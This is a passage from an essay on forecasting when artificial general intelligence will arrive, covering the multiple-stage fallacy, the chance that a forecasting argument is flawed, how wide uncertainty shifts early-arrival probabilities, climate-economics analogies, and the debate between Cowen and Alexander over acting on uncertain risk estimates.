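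The defence in the same discussion was that some help comes too late to matter. If training the first AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AGI can't speed up the building of the chips needed to train it. Only its predecessors can help, such as better specialised AI, or human-level AI that is too expensive for general use. Experience with existing AI gave no reason to expect that chip factories and power plants would suddenly be built much faster. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that AGI will remove every obstacle to its own creation, but it doesn't address the other kind of connection, where an unknown fact about the problem makes several conditions easier to meet at the same time.

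### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general worry in a 2016 essay, *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which works out to about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

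Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes with this method. They forget to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, or they assume it but adjust their estimates much less than they would if they had watched it happen. They leave out other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so every stage they add drags the total down, even if success at that stage is nearly certain. To get 74% from Trump's last two stages, a forecaster had to give them probabilities of something like 90% and 80%, which would have sounded rash to anyone who had read a lot about overconfidence.

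But the word "fallacy" goes too far. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's low estimate of the odds that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because they were much less likely. He wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone condemned it. One commenter remembered that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* also calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that a low advance probability for Trump might have been reasonable. It says Silver's error was to imply that even after surviving four stages, Trump would have no better than an even chance at each of the other two.

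People can also fail to multiply when they should, which *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a post on Tim van Gelder's blog, describes as a basic error of judgement. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, which is lower than most people would guess. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out the opposite problem, that listing many routes to an event can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one works, and someone who wanted a higher figure could always add more routes.

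Reluctance to use extreme probabilities doesn't explain much of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate. Their 10% chance that a pandemic derails AI may be too high, given that OpenAI released GPT-3 during one. But even if pandemics and depressions posed no threat, the estimate would rise only to about 0.5%. It is low almost entirely because of the technical conditions, especially those assigned 40%, 16% and 46%.

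The other routes matter much more, at least for someone worried about catastrophe. AI that could out-think any team of scientists might be dangerous at $1,000 an hour, without robots or a great expansion in the supply of chips. Leaving out the conditions on cost, robots and chips raises the product to 9%. AGI may not have to learn faster than people either, since a system that took ten years to train could then be copied any number of times. Leaving out that condition too raises the product to 23%. These figures are rough, because the remaining probabilities assume that the omitted conditions are met. Even so, people shouldn't quote 0.4% as the chance of AGI in the weaker sense, because the same estimates imply a chance at least 20 times as high.

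### The chance that the argument is wrong

A careful estimate, like an impossibility argument, leaves out the possibility that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Their main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by making a black hole. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. A report that gives a probability for X is really giving P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

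P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a flaw in the argument.

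Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in medical journals would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety argument for an American collider overlooked that nobody would be around to observe a universe in which such disasters were common. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed the mistake. Physicists nevertheless sometimes quote extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The chance of an undetected mistake in the analysis must be vastly greater than that.

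Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model ignored reactions in one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Anyone can check the calculation in the AGI estimate in a minute. Any error is likely to be in the model, meaning the choice of conditions and the assumption that AGI needs all of them.

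Suppose someone has 90% trust in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument and would give transformative AGI a 20% chance by 2043 if the argument were unsound. The formula gives

0.4% × 0.9 + 20% × 0.1 = 0.36% + 2% ≈ 2.4%

About five-sixths of the total comes from the possibility that the argument fails. The table shows the result for other assumptions.

| Trust in the argument | 5% chance if it is unsound | 20% chance if it is unsound | 50% chance if it is unsound |
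|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 15% |

P(X | not A) is the hardest of these numbers to choose. It is roughly the probability someone would give AGI if they found a hole in the argument and had to rely on everything else they knew. It shouldn't be 100%, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who would then say 5% can trust the argument only 90% and still keep a figure below 1%. So the chance that the argument is wrong doesn't by itself show that near-zero estimates are wrong. That also depends on the evidence that would be left without the argument.

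Extra uncertainty can raise a figure of 0.4% far more than it can lower it, since the figure can fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. The reverse is true of forecasts close to 100%. Suppose someone is 99% sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 because of a single argument. If they trust that argument 90% and would otherwise say 20%, their forecast should be about 91%.

A sceptic can reduce the problem by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. With 20% as the fallback, the total is about 0.6%. However, many arguments for a very low figure share an assumption, such as that human-level AI must work much as a person does. If that assumption is wrong, several of them may fail together.

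### What one in a million means

Some people go much further than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and say that the chance of human-level AI this century is one in a million or less. A well-calibrated person who makes such claims will be wrong about once in every million of them. Someone who made 100 equally difficult forecasts about technology every day would need 27 years to make a million, and would have to be wrong only about once in that time.

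People are nowhere near this good. In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who said there was one chance in a million that they were wrong turned out to be wrong about 5% of the time. A quiz is a different task from forecasting technology, but there is little reason to think that forecasting is easier. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it badly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. (Stories like this are a biased sample, of course, since nobody retells the many correct predictions that some machine wouldn't work.)

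A forecast of one in a million also requires near-certainty that every possible route to AGI will fail to get there in time, including routes the forecaster has never thought of. Suppose there is a 1% chance that current methods need only one more modest improvement to reach AGI and, if so, a 1% chance that somebody finds it in time. That route alone has a probability of one in 10,000, a hundred times the total forecast.

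By comparison, 0.4% is a modest claim. A forecaster who gives that figure can be wrong once in 250 similar forecasts, and good forecasters may well be that accurate on some kinds of question. Bouchard's figure of less than 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034 is between the two, though it covers only about eight years.

### When a tiny probability is right

A sceptic can fairly reply that people often give tiny probabilities, and rightly. A particular ticket's chance of winning a large lottery may be one in many millions. Ord and colleagues accept this, and note that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't judge probabilities below one in a million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend low numbers by pointing out that the chance of rolling two 20s in a row on a 20-sided die is 0.25%, which is lower than their figure for AGI, and nobody would call it overconfident.

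The sceptic can also point to imaginary inventions. If a stranger says that within 20 years engineers will build boots that cancel gravity, it would be silly to start at 50% just because the boots will either exist or not. Even 1% would be far too high. People can imagine thousands of such inventions, and if each had a 1% chance, dozens of them would be built. Some sceptics see AGI as another of these imaginary inventions.

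The small probabilities for the lottery and the die come from counting many equally likely outcomes. People have watched enough draws and rolls to know that this model works, so the chance that it is wrong is also small, and even if it is wrong, that gives no particular ticket a better chance than the rest. Nobody has a comparable list of equally likely outcomes for AGI.

The boots deserve a tiny probability for other reasons. They conflict with well-tested physics, nobody has made a pair that works even slightly, and no large industry is trying. None of this is true of AGI. Human brains show that physical systems can do the work, existing AI already does part of it, and some of the world's richest companies are spending heavily on the rest. AGI is also a fairly broad target, since any machine that could do the job would count. It could still be a long way off, but it shouldn't be grouped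 with things whose only support is that someone imagined them.

The sceptic's reply works better against detailed predictions. A prediction that AGI will arrive in March 2031, run on a particular kind of chip and replace most plumbers by the end of that year deserves a very low probability, because every added detail is another way to be wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition adds some requirements of this kind, namely low cost, good robots and massive production, so 0.4% is much easier to defend for their version of AGI than for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

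## Why wide uncertainty can be a reason for more concern

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. People who conclude from this that it is too early to worry are treating ignorance of the date as knowledge that it is far off. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the difference with the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He had no way of knowing that the first one would be ready to test in six years, but the warning was still worth having.

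A stronger claim is that the less we know about when advanced AI will arrive, the more concerned we should be. Whether that is true for a particular person depends on what they believed to begin with.

### How spread changes the chance of an early arrival

Suppose someone's median forecast for AGI is 40 years from now. The chance they give to the next 10 years depends on how widely they spread their probability around that median. A convenient shape for working this out is the lognormal distribution, which has the long tail of later dates that real forecasts tend to have. It is an ordinary bell curve drawn on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, so that 20 years and 80 years are equally far from 40. The chance of arrival is then

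P(arrival within *t* years) = Φ( ln(*t* / *m*) / σ )

where *m* is the median, σ measures the spread, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For 10 years and a median of 40, ln(10/40) is −1.39. If σ is 1, that is 1.39 standard deviations below the middle, and 8% of a bell curve lies below there. If σ is 0.5, it is 2.77 standard deviations below, and only 0.3% does.

| Median | Spread (σ) | 80% interval, in years from now | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
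|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.5 | 21 to 76 | 0.3% | 8% | 50% |
| 40 years | 1 | 11 to 144 | 8% | 24% | 50% |
| 40 years | 1.5 | 6 to 273 | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 3 to 9 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 years | 1 | 1 to 18 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1 to 34 | 68% | 82% | 92% |

Widening a forecast's distribution without moving its median pulls the chance of arrival by any given date towards 50%. That raises the chance for dates before the median and lowers it for dates after. With a median of 40 years, for example, tripling the spread makes arrival in the next 10 years about 60 times as likely. With a median of 5 years, the same change lowers the chance of arrival in the next 10 years from 92% to 68%.

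So an appeal to uncertainty counts against both very long and very short forecasts. If they come to trust their judgement less, someone who thinks AGI is a century away should raise their probability that it arrives in the next 20 years, and someone who expects it in two years should lower theirs. Ord's median is 12 years away, so he should also lower his probability for the next 20 years if he comes to trust his judgement less.

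The spread also needs some justification. If σ were 5 and the median 40 years, the chance of AGI arriving in the next 12 months would be 23%, which is a bold forecast. People can also be very uncertain without giving early dates any weight. A sceptic who can't decide between 50 years and 500 has a wide range, but none of it falls in the next 20 years. To persuade this sceptic, one has to go beyond saying that the future is hard to predict and cast doubt on their particular reasons for ruling out the next few decades, such as the belief that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet.

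### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky responded to the feeling that early arrival is too wild a claim to accept without overwhelming evidence. He estimated the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Many forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, but his argument about evidence doesn't depend on these estimates.

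Karnofsky thinks that when people find a claim too wild, they usually have in mind a simple view that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, we think of all the startups that weren't. We start with a low probability, and she has to show how her startup is different to raise it. Karnofsky looked for simple views that would make his own forecasts seem equally unlikely.

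The objection that had bothered Karnofsky most was that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one ever. He thought AI gave this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, but if humanity's future is about as long as its past, the starting probability for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that ours is clearly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. He conceded that his figure was still about 100 times higher than even a generous starting probability of 1 in 1,000, so he needed strong evidence. However, the objection applies mainly to his larger claim, which included a civilisation spreading across the galaxy and lasting billions of years, and someone can expect AGI by 2046 without believing any of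 that.

Another simple approach is to forecast from the fact that people have been trying to build AGI for decades and have always failed. An Open Philanthropy report estimated what this record implies for someone who otherwise knows only how much effort has gone into AI. The field dates from 1956 and investment has grown rapidly, so the next few decades will contain a large share of all the effort made by then. Success in that time is therefore more likely than it would be if people had already been trying for thousands of years. The report's best guesses for the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

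Karnofsky called these figures "not much lower" than his own, which is fair for 2036 but not for 2100. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, while his two-thirds means odds of 2 to 1, which are eight times as high. To move from 20% to two-thirds, he needed evidence eight times as likely to appear if transformative AI arrives this century as if it doesn't. People who make near-zero forecasts need strong evidence too, because going from 8% to 1% cuts the odds almost ninefold, and the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet doesn't justify that by itself.

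Karnofsky took the objection from economic growth more seriously. The world economy had grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the AI he described might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If a change that large were close, growth should perhaps have been speeding up already, but in rich countries it was slowing down. He said this made him especially sceptical of arrival by 2036. For later dates, he answered that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history. One extrapolation of that pattern reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but its author warned that it suggests only that an upswing is plausible. Economists also dispute whether the acceleration was ever a steady trend.

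He also rejected the idea that experts have always said AGI was coming soon. A review of old predictions found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about software for particular business tasks, and few experts then predicted human-level AI in the medium term.

These replies make it hard to dismiss early arrival before looking at the evidence. They don't show that advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and Karnofsky left that argument to later essays. He also objected more generally that a rule of disbelieving anything that sounds too important would mislead people who actually lived at a turning point.

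### The argument from a 1% chance

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that we need far less than Karnofsky's probabilities to justify taking AI risk seriously. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later.
2. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within 5 years.
3. We can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
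4. We shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction, or of people losing control of their future.
5. Therefore AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

An AI researcher who replied to him thought 1% was too high. The researcher argued that out of all the decades in which superintelligence might arrive, any particular one has a chance "way less than 1%", and that nothing about current AI raises it, because language models lack abilities that superintelligence would need. Fast progress at the start of a field proves little. In 1843 Ada Lovelace was already warning people not to get carried away by Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and the first general-purpose electronic computer took another century.

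This objection starts from a lower probability than it may seem to. If the probability is spread evenly, each decade gets less than 1% only if there are more than 100 decades, or over a thousand years. Chappell thinks some decades deserve much more than others. He would expect superintelligence to arrive soon after AI had begun to surprise almost everyone and some experts had begun to take it seriously, rather than before any such signs or centuries after them. He finds it incredible that our period wouldn't be among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. If superintelligence were equally likely to follow any of 100 such periods, each would get 1%. This estimate is rough, since nobody knows how many such periods there will be, but it is more reasonable than treating all decades alike.

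Chappell says Lovelace could have thought her own time unusually promising and still been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle. He is defending a 1% chance, and one case in which progress hit an obstacle is weak evidence against it.

The researcher's better argument, that language models are irrelevant to superintelligence, is like the impossibility arguments in that it supports a figure below 1% only for someone nearly certain of it. If there is a 5% chance that the models are relevant, and a 20% chance of superintelligence within a decade if they are, that alone contributes 1%. Another participant in the discussion started from a 25% chance over the next century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. They cut the figure for the coming decade by a factor of five, to 0.5%, and still thought it was worth worrying about.

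The researcher also said that plenty of people were already working on AI risk and that nobody could usefully study a technology that didn't exist. If those claims are right, they weaken the case for more work whether the probability is 1% or 50%. Some of these objections don't affect Chappell's conclusion, because it doesn't say how much anyone should spend, or on what. But it does assume that people should act on a rough figure like 1%. The economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Scott Alexander debated a similar question in 2023.

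### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution over arrival dates, which is a stronger claim than saying we can't rule out early arrival. One of his two reasons is that well-informed people disagree. A narrow forecast implies that people who disagree with it have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly, but if they are equally well informed, they should see more clearly about half the time. They also come from different fields and know things that no single person can judge.

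Ord's other reason is that the experts' forecasts are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier. Epoch AI also collected leading estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

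Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that advanced AI arrives in the next five years at about 1 in 5. He thinks even a range this wide can help people avoid some common mistakes. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor notes that experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, and carries on as if it won't. Ministers who hear that AI might arrive early or late could make the same mistake by choosing whichever date suits them. Planning for the most likely period isn't much better. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo put the chances at 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next and 37% for later ones, so a plan that assumed the next term would probably be wrong.

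The argument from disagreement makes near-zero forecasts hard to defend. Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at almost zero, while the people she disagrees with put it at 60% on average. If she thinks there is even a 1 in 50 chance that they are right and she is wrong, her forecast should be about 1.2%. To stay below 1%, she has to give their opinions almost no weight.

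She might reply that Ord chose the wrong experts. Nearly all his examples come from people who take forecasts of advanced AI seriously, and those who think the subject is silly seldom publish a distribution. That is a fair complaint, and counting them would move the average later. But it would still leave plenty of probability on the next 20 years unless they greatly outnumbered everyone else. The forecasters also read and talk to one another, so their opinions aren't fully independent. One commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay found it hard to tell how much of their own view came from other people. Deferring to others widened this commenter's distribution, moving the median later but also raising the chance of a very early arrival, as the table above would suggest for someone with a fairly late median.

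Some of the uncertainty about timing comes from vagueness about what is being forecast. In a reply to a reader, Ord defended his loose definition of transformative AI. He argued that if he instead forecast when AI would replace 99% of remote jobs, he would have to work out how hard the last 1% were to replace. People might keep some of those jobs for legal or personal reasons unrelated to how powerful AI is.

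The disagreement Ord relies on could also shrink. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from several independent methods have moved earlier, and that the gap between the most and least optimistic has narrowed. If that continues, Ord's argument will support a narrower distribution than his. Sarma and colleagues still think experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter, and advise decision-makers not to wait for a consensus.

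### Whether a clear warning will come

Ord also thinks that waiting is a mistake, because the uncertainty probably won't clear up until transformative AI is upon us, when only the crudest responses will be left. Yudkowsky had made this argument in a 2017 essay, claiming that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning no event before AGI itself that would make everyone agree it was close and that it was time to act.

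The comparison comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. A student who was alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. A student sitting with two actors told to seem unconcerned responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only calm faces. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but makes it acceptable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

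He argued that signs of AGI would always be ambiguous, like smoke. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than many had supposed. Every later achievement could be read the same way. Researchers would keep saying AGI was far off because they found their own work difficult, as people working on the hardest current problems always do.

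He also doubted that people who confidently gave distant dates had any real model of progress. At a conference where leading researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%. The second prediction held for the two years, but models passed 90% in 2019, which shows how little a safe two-year forecast implies about the third year.

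Grace (2021), who also led the survey of AI researchers, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger. But she thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms, because people often ignore real ones. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, students in a group stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She argues that society mostly comes to recognize dangers as evidence builds up, a few people risk looking foolish, and it gradually becomes easier for others to join them. People came to accept that the Earth is round, for example, without any single event that settled it for everyone at once.

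Events since 2017 support parts of both views. No achievement has brought agreement about when AGI will arrive, even though experts now argue about whether it is already here. But even without agreement, heads of AI companies, academics and government advisers now publicly discuss AGI arriving within a few years. This change was gradual, much as Grace described.

Yudkowsky has a useful test for people who feel too uncertain to act. It asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, their hesitation has more to do with other people's opinions than with not knowing the date.

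### Flight, fission and hindsight

Yudkowsky used forecasts by Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi to show that even insiders can't see a breakthrough coming. Wright had predicted that flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one himself. Outsiders did worse. In October 1903, about two months before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

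*If Anyone Builds It* gives Wilbur Wright's prediction as a thousand years, not fifty, and both versions are recollections from after the event. Fermi's 90% confidence left a 10% chance that he was wrong, which was a reasonable forecast in 1939. Szilard later recalled that when Fermi called this a remote possibility, their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if it meant they might all die of it. Fermi's case is therefore a better example of a modest probability that justified action than of an expert who missed what was coming.

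The larger problem is that Yudkowsky chose his cases knowing how they turned out. Nuclear fusion would have supported the opposite conclusion. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but seventy years later no power station runs on it. To judge how reliable an expert's "fifty years" is, one would need a list of all such predictions, including those about inventions that did take fifty years or never arrived.

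Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also called flight decades away when it really was. He argues only that people make the same prediction whether the invention is near or far. If so, the prediction is weak evidence about the date, and anyone who hears it should rely on their other evidence. A sceptic therefore can't justify a near-zero estimate solely on the grounds that experts can't see how to build AGI. This doesn't show that AGI is near, because for most imagined inventions the other evidence points to a long wait.

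Flight and fission may also be poor comparisons for AI. A few people built the first aeroplane with little publicity, and a secret wartime project built the bomb. AI companies release new models every few months, and anybody can test them. Outsiders can see much more of the progress than they could in 1903 or 1942, even if they can't tell how much further it has to go.

### What climate economics adds

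Climate research by Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, shows that uncertainty should make people more concerned if each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3 °C, the damage is 9 units. An even chance of 1 °C or 5 °C has the same average warming, but its average damage is (1 + 25) / 2, or 13. The average is higher because 5 °C does 16 units more damage than 3 °C, while 1 °C does only 8 units less. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any damage curve that bends upwards.

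Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated this with lognormal distributions that all averaged 3 °C. When they increased the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 °C, the average damage rose from about 9 to 15. The chance of more than 5 °C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2 °C also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%, but the severe outcomes added more damage than these milder ones avoided.

How much extreme outcomes matter depends on how fast their probability falls as they get worse, compared with how fast the damage rises. The economist Martin Weitzman made this comparison for climate change in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He took two distributions that both give a 15% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at least 4.5 °C of warming. In the one with a thin tail, the chance of at least 10 °C is less than one in a million. In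 the one with a fat tail, it is 1.4%. But a fat tail matters little unless the estimated damage is also large. A standard economic model put the damage from 10 °C at only 19% of world output. If that loss came two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to the economy growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2%, and no plausible tail could make it look like a catastrophe.

Weitzman's earlier "dismal theorem" says that the expected benefit of limiting warming can be infinite. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up nearly everything it produces to prevent climate change. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that the theorem holds only if losses can become infinitely bad. If losses have a limit, even a very high one, the expected benefit is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

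For AI, the equivalent of extra warming is an earlier arrival, which leaves less time to prepare. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if AGI arrived today and halves with every ten years of preparation. If AGI were certain to arrive in 20 years, the risk would be 5%. If it were equally likely to arrive in 5 years or 35, the average would still be 20 years, but the risk would be about 8%. The climate argument applies fully in this example because the early years of preparation reduce the risk most, so arriving 15 years sooner adds more risk than arriving 15 years later removes.

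Preparation may not work like that, though. Perhaps it achieves little until a safety method is ready in 15 years, and then lowers the risk from 20% to 4%. If AGI were certain to arrive in 20 years, the risk would be 4%, and an even chance of it arriving in 5 or 35 years would raise the risk to 12%. But if AGI were certain to arrive in 10 years, the risk would be 20%, and an even chance of it arriving in 2 or 18 years would lower the risk to 12%. So if someone expects AGI before the method is ready, more uncertainty about the date should make them less worried, because it leaves more chance that AGI will arrive later.

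The analogy also fails because the long tail in climate forecasts consists of very high temperatures, which are the dangerous outcomes, while the long tail in AGI forecasts consists of very late dates, which are usually safer. The dangerous side of an AGI forecast is short, because AGI can't arrive before today. Weitzman's fat tails therefore don't by themselves add any danger to AI timelines.

This affects what to hold fixed when testing the effect of uncertainty. Lewandowsky and colleagues fixed the mean, which was cautious in their case because the median temperature fell as the spread grew. For AGI, fixing the mean would exaggerate the danger. If the mean stays at 40 years while σ rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, the chance of arrival within 10 years rises from 0.6% to 19% to 43%. Most of that increase comes from the median dropping from 35 years to 13, so the forecaster has become much more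 confident of an early arrival as well as more uncertain. The table near the start of this section keeps the median fixed to avoid this.

One result from the climate research needs no assumption about how fast damage grows. If engineers expect the sea to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, they have to raise a dike by about a metre to keep the flood risk unchanged. People who will accept only a 10% chance of being unprepared for AGI need a similar margin. If their median forecast is 40 years, they need to be ready in 21 years if σ is 0.5, 11 years if it is 1, and 6 years if it is 1.5.

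All of this assumes that later arrival is safer, which may not be true in every respect. Ord points out that by 2035 export controls could have pushed China into building a stronger domestic chip industry, and that people who had warned about AI for years might have lost their influence because nothing had happened. If delay makes some dangers worse, a wide range of possible arrival dates gives reasons for concern about late arrival as well as early arrival.

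## Why others say such uncertain numbers should not guide action

Chappell's argument requires only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, but it also requires people to act on a figure that nobody can measure. Some critics object to acting on such a figure, though they don't necessarily think advanced AI is far off. Some of them think that when the future is this uncertain, no single feared outcome deserves much weight. Others think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a guess.

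### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and may have helped cause Europe's religious wars. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea this would happen, and Cowen thinks people today are no better at foreseeing the long-run effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as fairly unlikely.

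He also explains why thoughtful people talk themselves into alarm. Destruction is easier than creation, so it is easier to imagine AI killing everyone than to imagine thousands of institutions adapting. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch will therefore become more pessimistic the longer they go on, and will mistake their accumulating arguments for foresight.

This is a fair warning about how people reach their beliefs, but it doesn't establish how likely disaster is. Cowen also recommends agnosticism while predicting that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that AI could help with other existential risks. The printing press example is reassuring only because we already know how it turned out.

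Cowen's practical argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on agnosticism. He imagines being asked whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, waiting might hand the lead to China, and there was no prospect of international cooperation. If so, every choice carries risk, but some choices are riskier than others, and safeguards could still make a difference. Cowen accepts part of this, since he supports technical work on alignment and has funded some of it. He objects mainly to coercion. In a conversation described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that was far from certain.

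### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He said people had been making the same mistake about AI timelines for years. He then tried three versions of the argument in search of a respectable one, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

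The first version appeals to a low base rate. It holds that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander replies that nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for machines cleverer than people. One can get a base rate of roughly 0% by counting about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, or roughly 100% by counting about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one.

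Neither count is strong evidence. The earlier species didn't design their successors, and some lived alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of years. The inventions are a better comparison, but a hundred of them are too few to show that the risk from each is very low. If each had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving them all (0.99 to the power of 100).

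In the second version of the argument, there are so many possible futures that each one, including extinction, gets only a small probability. Alexander answers that, by this reasoning, anyone could push the chance that the aliens attack below 1% just by thinking of more stories in which they are scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium. Listing stories doesn't make them equally likely, and extinction could happen in many different futures. If there were 100 equally likely futures and everyone died in 20 of them, each future would have a 1% chance, but the chance of extinction would be 20%. Cowen's point does apply to a detailed account of how AI would kill everyone, which should get a low probability.

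The third version treats anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander compares it to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence against such spread either.

Alexander shows that uncertainty alone is no reason to feel safe. He does less to answer Cowen's claims that the old stability was ending anyway and that a slowdown would have downsides of its own. Someone could accept his starship example and still think governments would handle AI badly.

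### Whether total ignorance means 50%

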